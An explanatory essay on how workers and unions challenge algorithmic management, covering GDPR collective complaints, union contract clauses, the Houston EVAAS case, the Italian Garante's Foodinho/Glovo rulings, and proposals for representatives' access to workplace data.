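Article 80 of the GDPR already applies throughout the EU, unlike the directive's rules. It lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, and to claim compensation if national law allows. The organisation must be active in data protection, which may exclude some unions. Countries can also let organisations act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation acting without authorisation need not identify a particular victim in advance, which protects workers who are afraid to give their names.

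The French complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers led to the €825 million fine. Acting together can therefore bring a large penalty, but the money goes to the state and the fine doesn't clear any driver's record.

### Agreements that restrict discipline based on software

Unions can also bargain over what an employer may do with a record. The 2018–2023 contract between the parcel company UPS and the Teamsters, an American union, barred the company from relying solely on GPS data to dismiss a driver for a first offence. The clause made an exception for dishonesty, defined as intent to defraud the company.

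The clause would protect a driver if a bad GPS signal placed them outside the delivery area. It would protect them less if UPS accused them of faking a delivery, because that is an accusation of dishonesty. The word "solely" also weakens the clause, since a supervisor's statement might only repeat what the GPS map shows. The false location also stays on file. But drivers can enforce the clause through the union's grievance procedure, unlike a company policy.

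In Spain, the 2021 collective agreement for banks gives employees a right not to be subject to decisions based exclusively on automated variables, except where the law allows them. An employee who disagrees with such a decision can ask for a person to intervene. These rights closely resemble those in Article 22 of the GDPR, so the agreement may add little beyond giving unions a contractual basis for a dispute. No published study appears to count how many workers either provision has helped.

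A case in Houston, Texas, offers better evidence of a union restricting the use of scores. The teachers' union sued the school district, which evaluated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimated their effect on pupils' test results. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teachers could not check their scores because the model's details were proprietary. Individual corrections were also close to impossible, because the district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, at great cost, and could change their colleagues' scores.

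In 2017 a federal judge let the union's due process claim go to trial, and the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The settlement removed the most serious consequence of the scores but didn't establish which scores were wrong.

### The Italian decisions on Foodinho

In its first decision about delivery riders, in June 2021, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) fined Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million. It also ordered Foodinho to change how it handled riders' data and to check that its booking and order-assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). A Milan court annulled the fine as excessive because it equalled 7.29% of Foodinho's annual worldwide turnover.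 Italy's Court of Cassation later ruled that judges may change the amount of such a fine as well as annul it, the law firm Portolano Cavallo reports.

The second investigation began after a rider, Sebastian Galassi, had a fatal road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. Two days after the accident, Glovo sent a message to his account saying that it had deactivated him for breaking its terms and conditions. Foodinho blamed human error. The Garante disagreed, because although an employee had closed the account by hand, the system then sent the same message it sent after every change of status. The system had fabricated a record of misconduct, and it would do so again for anyone whose account was closed for an innocent reason.

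Inspectors visited Foodinho in December 2022 and twice in 2023. They found that about 36,500 riders had been active in 2022, and that the company had deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked accounts 53,861 times. Many blocks had ordinary causes, such as an expired document or too much undeposited cash, so these figures don't measure errors.

#### The score

An "excellence score" determined how early riders could book shifts, and the best shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day. The score covered the rider's last 28 days of use. In Florence it had four parts:

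| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
| Work in busy weekend shifts | 17% |
| Missed shifts | 5% |

The software rescaled each part against the other riders in the city, so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 5:

rescaled value = 5 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If everyone in a city scored between 4 and 5, a rider with 4.5 would end up with 2.5. The rescaling could therefore turn a small difference, including one caused by a few unfair ratings, into a large one.

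Riders could see their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but not which order or customer each came from, and they could lodge only a "general" objection. The Garante considered it at least extremely difficult to contest a rating this way. It also noted that Foodinho had not said how it handled these objections or what came of them.

The company's servers held another figure that riders couldn't see. Independent researchers had found a "hidden rating" in the app, and Glovo declined to comment on it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*. The inspectors established that it was a leftover from an older version and that the system gave every Italian rider the same 4.5. Foodinho learned of it only through the inspection. The number was apparently harmless, but a company that doesn't know a score exists can't correct it or disclose it in reply to an access request.

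#### The evidence of human review

Foodinho said that people decided whether to deactivate riders. A rider suspected of fraud received an email, lost access and had six days to reply before staff made a final decision. But the automatic message sent with each change of status read as final and didn't mention that the rider could respond.

The company submitted an expert report analysing its deactivation records to show that people were involved in deactivations. The Garante examined the database query behind the report and found that it selected only records containing an operator's email address. The sample would therefore have missed any deactivation the software carried out by itself. The Garante could spot this because it had the query, which an individual rider would be very unlikely to obtain.

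Foodinho also said that it didn't deactivate riders for passing orders on to others, but its own data listed "reassignments" as the reason for some disconnections. The Garante concluded that the score, the assignment of orders, the blocks and at least some deactivations were solely automated decisions, and that Foodinho had not provided the safeguards Article 22 requires.

#### The orders and what changed

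The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. It also ordered the company to:

- Stop using facial recognition and delete the biometric data within 30 days.
- Rewrite the deactivation and block messages within 60 days.
- Give riders human intervention, a chance to state their view and a way to contest automated decisions, also within 60 days.
- Begin checking the accuracy of its algorithms' results within 60 days and finish within another 90.
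- Prevent improper or discriminatory uses of customer feedback.
- Comply with the Italian rule that technology capable of monitoring workers remotely needs an agreement with union representatives or official authorisation.

These orders address the causes of false records, and the accuracy check goes further than most individual remedies. But the Garante did not require Foodinho to reopen past deactivations or find the riders whom the selfie bug had blocked.

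The Garante wrote that Foodinho had made no significant changes to its handling of riders' data since the 2021 decision. During the second case, the company removed the fixed 4.5 rating and deleted "bad rating" and "many reassignments" from the list of possible reasons for closing an account. It had drafted better messages, but only in English, and wasn't using them yet.

The company's general manager for Italy told a Milan court that it had abolished its incentive system by January 2026. He also said that from May 2025 it had deleted the historical data on riders' shifts on its privacy officer's instructions. It therefore couldn't produce the records a judge had requested in a case that four riders had brought over their employment status and pay since 2019, as LaPresse (2026) reports. The Garante had ordered Foodinho to set proper retention periods. Deleting old data often protects workers,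 but in this case it removed evidence the riders needed.

A separate criminal investigation concerns pay. Foodinho has been under judicial control, a form of court supervision, since February 2026. In August it offered riders €14 an hour instead of €10. Milan prosecutors replied that its algorithm omits an average of three of every ten hours worked (Vinciguerra, 2026, *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l’algoritmo*). If they are right, a rider would receive €98 for ten hours at the new rate, or €9.80 an hour. The prosecutors asked the judge to reject the company's plan for ending the supervision (Il Post, 2026, *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario*). The average across many riders points to the formula as the cause, which a single rider might miss by taking the missing hours for a payslip error.

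Other organisations can reuse the Garante's findings. Glovo supplies its app to subsidiaries in several countries, so EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* urges unions and campaigners elsewhere to send the decision to their own regulators, though those regulators don't have to act on it.

### How organisations respond to challenges

Foodinho's defence resembles a wider pattern in how organisations respond to disputes over AI systems. Pi and colleagues collected 87 such disputes from an incident database, earlier research and the news, and analysed 43 in detail. They looked for cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an organisation, and sorted the organisations' responses into six types.

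| Response | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said that it only supplied hiring software and that employers made the decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | An eating disorders charity's executive accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | Arkansas argued that people who lost care hours had to finish its internal appeals before suing |
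| Defend the system, or blame its operators | Detroit's police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on poor investigative work, not facial recognition |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for care budgets a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit of the system |

Arkansas's concession gave individuals relief but left the faulty system in use, the opposite of what happened at Foodinho. Pi and colleagues also found cases in which an organisation changed its system before anyone harmed by it had received a remedy. A union that wants a remedy for the people harmed and a change to the system should therefore ask for both.

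Disputes ended fastest when the harm was immediate, the organisation was clearly responsible and it had an alternative that was easy to adopt. In 2020, for example, Britain withdrew an algorithm that graded school-leavers. Where those conditions are missing, even a legal victory may change little for years. Idaho, for instance, agreed in 2017 to replace its formula but still hadn't fully done so by 2026. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat enforcement as a separate stage and plan for it from the start.

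The study can't show how often challenges succeed, because it selected well-documented public disputes, only a few of which concern work. An employer's resistance to a challenge can also be legitimate. The French regulator objected to Amazon's scanner indicators, but Amazon fought the case and the country's highest administrative court found them lawful.

### The Oxford proposals and employers' objections

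In the warehouse example, a union could find the faulty scanner only if enough pickers each made an access request and shared the reply. In *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy brief published in June 2026, Adams-Prassl proposes a simpler process. Employers would have to give workers' representatives the same information about a system that individual workers receive, and answer further questions about it within a month. If individual workers consented, representatives could also obtain those workers' data as a continuous machine-readable feed. Representatives could sue and file regulatory complaints on behalf of groups.

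Not all 16 pickers would need to consent. If six agreed, their representative could expect to see about nine idle periods in 30 shifts with scanner 118, compared with four or five in 90 shifts with other scanners. That difference would be enough to justify testing the scanner.

Another of the brief's eight options would let individual workers have a decision rectified if the facts or reasons behind it proved wrong, which goes further than the GDPR's right to rectification. The brief also recommends requiring annual impact assessments and consulting workers' representatives about the purchase and configuration of systems.

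Employers can object to the cost. A large warehouse could export its scan data fairly easily, but a small firm that rents its software may depend on the supplier to build the export. The annual assessments would probably cost more than the exports, because someone has to write them and consult workers each time. Requiring suppliers to include a standard export would spread part of the expense over all their customers.

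Another objection is that the information could include trade secrets or the thresholds of fraud checks. Under Adams-Prassl's proposal, employers could remove confidential technical and commercial details from the public version of an assessment, but representatives and regulators would receive the full text, with measures to protect confidentiality. Employers may still doubt that every representative will keep the full text secret. Workers may also have doubts, because a feed of their data could reveal their medical leave to a colleague on the works council.

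Consultation also takes time. Heise's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, accepts that talks with works councils can occasionally slow the introduction of new systems but considers the time well spent. Delay also hurts workers when the change would fix an error. If a new rule would stop the software from counting scanner failures as idle time, the pickers need it at once. An agreement should therefore let the employer make urgent corrections first and discuss them afterwards.
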